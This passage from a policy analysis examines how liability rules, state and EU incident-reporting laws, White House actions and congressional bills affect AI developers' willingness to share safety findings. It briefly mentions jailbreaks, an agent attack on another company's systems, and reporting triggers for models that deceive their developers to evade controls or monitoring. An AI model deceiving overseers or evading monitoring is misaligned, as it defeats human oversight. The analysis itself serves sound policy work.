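An agency that receives a report could promise not to penalize the developer for what the report reveals, but a promise from the FTC, for example, wouldn't bind the Justice Department or a state attorney general. Congress could bar penalties by every agency, state and federal. Even then, a family suing the developer could prove everything it could have proved without that law, and collect damages.

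The strongest protection removes liability for the harm itself. Under it, the patient's family could prove that the developer knew about the flaw and released the model anyway, and still recover nothing from the developer. According to *AI Liability, Cyber Risks, and the Rise of Autonomous Coding* (2026), an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give AI developers this protection for "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in property damage, as long as they met conditions that include not having acted intentionally. OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. The family could probably still sue under SB 3444, because one death and $100 million in damage fall below those thresholds.

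Sharing may become worthwhile for a developer even without immunity. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, sharing raised the plaintiff's chance of proving knowledge from 30 to 70 percent, and the developer's expected liability from $1.2 million to $2.8 million. A bar on using the report as evidence would return the chance to about 30 percent. If the tester then halved the risk of an attack, the developer's expected liability would be 0.02 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $600,000, which is half what it would face if it had stayed silent.

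However, none of these protections would stop officials from delaying a release or restricting exports after reading the report.

### Duties to report in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments have made it similar to California's law.

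The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026.

The table is based on the laws and the code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also gives New York's deadline, and IAPP's *A view from DC* also gives the range of state penalties.

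| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Similar to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
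| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may send reports to other agencies and the federal government | Appears similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
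| Clause on admissions | None apparent | None apparent | The code recognizes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it can't bind a court |

The utility developer wouldn't have to report its finding as an incident under any of these laws, because nobody had attacked anything yet. California's reporting duty probably wouldn't apply even after the attack. The gang directed the model, so the developer hadn't lost control of it, and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If the patient had died in Germany, her death would probably have triggered the European duty, and the developer would have had 10 days to report it under the code.

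Developers must disclose some findings even without an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, though they may redact details to protect trade secrets and security. Signatories of the European code give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The code lists cyberattacks among the risks they must assess, so a signatory could hardly leave out the utility flaw.

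A European regulator that can fine a developer might learn about a safety flaw while CAISI, which can't impose fines, does not. In that case, the developer would gain less by withholding the finding from CAISI, because it has already reported the flaw to a regulator that can penalize it.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in California's law. State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Three of the law's four triggers require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, so breaking into another company's systems isn't enough by itself.

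LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. This is only weak evidence that a legal duty leads companies to report, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. GovAI, a research organization, also points out that the European rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other.

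Britain has no equivalent duty for AI developers. In October 2026 the government announced that it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It has yet to work out the details with Parliament and technical experts.

### The White House's demands and offers

In mid-October 2026, the leaders of the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but they didn't specify the consequences. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, so the warning relied on whatever powers agencies already had. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for deciding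 how the government should deal with AI.

The task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The utility finding would fit this system better than it fits any of the laws in the table. But Michael also wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and a developer that sells to the military might hesitate to report jailbreaks to an official who can influence its contracts.

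On October 16 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes them. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, and a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

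These definitions cover the Hugging Face attack, which California's threshold missed. They exclude the utility flaw, because an agent that obeys a malicious prompt counts as "instructed". A developer could therefore follow the practices and never report the most dangerous thing its staff knew users could do with the model.

The task force turned to incentives at its November 12 meeting, where it encouraged agencies to ease their enforcement after cyberattacks. Accounts differ on which companies this would help.

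Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed administration official, that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The official said agencies' old standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* also names AI companies and calls the policy a safe harbor, but it adds little support because it is a software vendor's blog post and gives the wrong date for the meeting.

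Relying on a statement from an administration spokesperson, Reuters reported that the relief under discussion was for operators of critical infrastructure. Reporting by AI developers was a separate topic, on which Michael described progress toward national standards. CNA carried the Reuters account, as did The Express Tribune in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

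Geller's article in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes the policy as relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. He quotes a passage about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes the victims of an attack, not the company whose model carried it out.

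The accounts agree that the administration wants to reduce the legal risk of reporting cyberattacks. Relief for victims is the best documented part of the policy, because two news organizations describe it and one quotes the policy's reasoning. An AI company could benefit as a victim, as Hugging Face might have. It is unclear whether a developer would get relief for reporting what its own models did, and the only source for the 12-month limit is an unnamed official.

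Even if the advice covers developers, it wouldn't protect them much. The task force only urged agencies to act, so an agency could decline. The advice doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It concerns incidents, not flaws that a developer finds in its own tests. Federal agencies also generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so an agency could receive a report during the 12 months and seek penalties later unless it had promised not to.

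A developer whose agent hacks someone also can't easily judge how much a promise not to enforce would be worth, because it is unclear whether the waived penalty would apply in the first place. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether officials could use the main federal hacking law, the FTC's powers or only some new statute.

### Proposals for protection and for stricter duties

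GovAI recommends extending developers' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. It also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, and to pilot safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports.

Such a pilot could sensibly start with near misses. Nobody was harmed in these cases, so waiving penalties wouldn't deprive anyone of compensation. A pilot would also commit the government to less than a permanent law would, which is useful because similar protections in other industries have a mixed record.

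Kolt and colleagues proposed a reciprocal system in which developers must share safety information to receive it. This would preserve plaintiffs' rights and enforcement agencies' powers, but it would not address lawyers' fear that a report will end up in court.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three approaches to liability. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability. The "carrot" is immunity for developers that take measures such as accepting outside audits and disclosing information. The "net" is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without proof of blame.

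A no-fault scheme could considerably change the utility developer's decision. If the family could collect from a fund without proving what the developer knew, the write-up would no longer affect its compensation, and the developer would risk less by sharing it. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries in a similar way since 1988, using a tax on each dose. An AI fund would be harder to finance fairly, because nobody knows how often a model will help cause a disaster or how much it will cost. If every developer paid the same rate, the fund would also give them little reason to make their models safer.

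Several bills in Congress would create federal reporting duties. In the table below, the first two deadlines come from the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. CFO Dive describes the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models, and Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act. The details of Anthropic's draft come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

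| Proposal | What developers would report | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Safety incidents | 72 hours | The Commerce Department could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | No penalty specified |
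| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Major safety incidents; outside evaluators would also report imminent risks | 72 hours for evaluators | The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model |

Only the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would clearly cover the utility finding, because it applies to dangerous capabilities even if they haven't caused harm. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours, so more people would quickly learn about a flaw the developer may not have fixed.

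All four proposals would make the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, more of a regulator. Developers now talk to CAISI partly because it can't punish them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that shared a finding with CAISI's testers would be sharing it with a department that could suspend its model. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting what the testers may pass on, but officials who must stop a catastrophe would have good reason to want whatever the testers know.

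Most of these proposals wouldn't block the family's lawsuit. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the Great American AI Act wouldn't change state common-law remedies. For three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity law's protections for sharing threat information, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those protections wouldn't block the family's suit either.

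Anthropic's draft has attracted the most criticism. It would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on reporting critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

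Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

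The draft's high threshold might make developers more willing to share findings, since few findings could lead to a court order. But evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours of completing an assessment. This could make developers less willing to share, because one that revealed such a risk would have little time to fix the flaw before it was reported.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty, or whether complying with it would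 protect a developer in court.

Any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. It may lose its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Congress is therefore moving toward more duties for developers, with no sign of new protection for what they report.

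### Objections to protecting reports

One objection to immunity is that it would make developers less careful. Suppose the utility developer has reported its flaw and could spend another $500,000 on the patch to cut the risk of an attack from 4 percent to 2 percent, preventing $2 million in expected harm. If reporting had already freed the developer from liability for the harm, the extra work would save it nothing. If the law had only barred use of the report as evidence, the work would lower its expected liability by $600,000, which is more than the work would cost.

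Supporters of immunity can reply that developers would have to earn it, for example through the audits in Haykel's "carrot". But an auditor can confirm that a developer has a process for fixing flaws more easily than judge whether a particular patch is good enough, as the family's jury would have to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a framework of mandatory evaluations. The objection seems right about immunity for the harm itself. It is much weaker against waiving a fine or restricting the use of a report, because the developer would still pay for the damage it caused.

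Critics also worry that developers would report trivial findings to gain legal protection. A developer could send CAISI 3,000 test logs, mention the attack on the utility in one of them, and later claim protection for everything it sent. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting developers only for flaws that they describe clearly, rank by seriousness and plan to fix. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that someone check whether they follow those plans.

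If a developer can't tell beforehand whether its description of a safety finding will be clear enough to qualify for legal protection, its lawyers may treat the protection as worthless. A short form with required fields, such as the prompts used, the success rate and the status of any patch, would be easier to comply with than a general standard of candor. CAISI would also need enough staff to read the forms.

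Victims could lose evidence even if the law made only a developer's reports to CAISI privileged. In principle, they could still request the developer's internal write-up, but lawyers who handle data breaches have shown how companies adapt to protections like this. A lawyer might tell staff to describe flaws only in the reports, which would leave victims with no internal write-up to request.

The protection should depend on the developer keeping ordinary records of the prompts, results and dates in its own files, where plaintiffs could obtain them. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would help, although its purpose is to support investigations. A family suing the developer might lose access to the staff's frank opinion of a patch, but it could still have an expert rerun the prompts.

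A more basic objection is that developers don't need protection if the law penalizes them for failing to report. Drivers have to report serious accidents even though the report may help the other driver sue. When OpenAI's Jason Kwon endorsed mandatory reporting in Australia, he didn't ask for immunity in return, at least in the published accounts of the hearing.

Whether penalties would be enough depends on their size and the chance of getting caught. In the worked example, sharing the finding cost the developer an extra $1.6 million in expected liability if the tester achieved nothing. If a law required developers to report such findings, a maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, wouldn't outweigh that cost even if the state were certain to discover the failure to report. With fines of $1 million a day, as in the Great American AI Act, and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected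 fine would reach $1.6 million after 16 days. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, so even a 0.3 percent chance of the maximum would outweigh the added liability.

Large fines can therefore replace legal protection as a way to get developers to report findings they already have, though smaller fines would work if the law limited how plaintiffs could use the reports. But a developer can't be fined for failing to report the results of a test it never ran. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and allowing fines if they don't follow it. Developers write these plans themselves, however, and can promise little. The European code gives them less freedom, since signatories have to test for cyberattack risks even if they expect unfavorable results.
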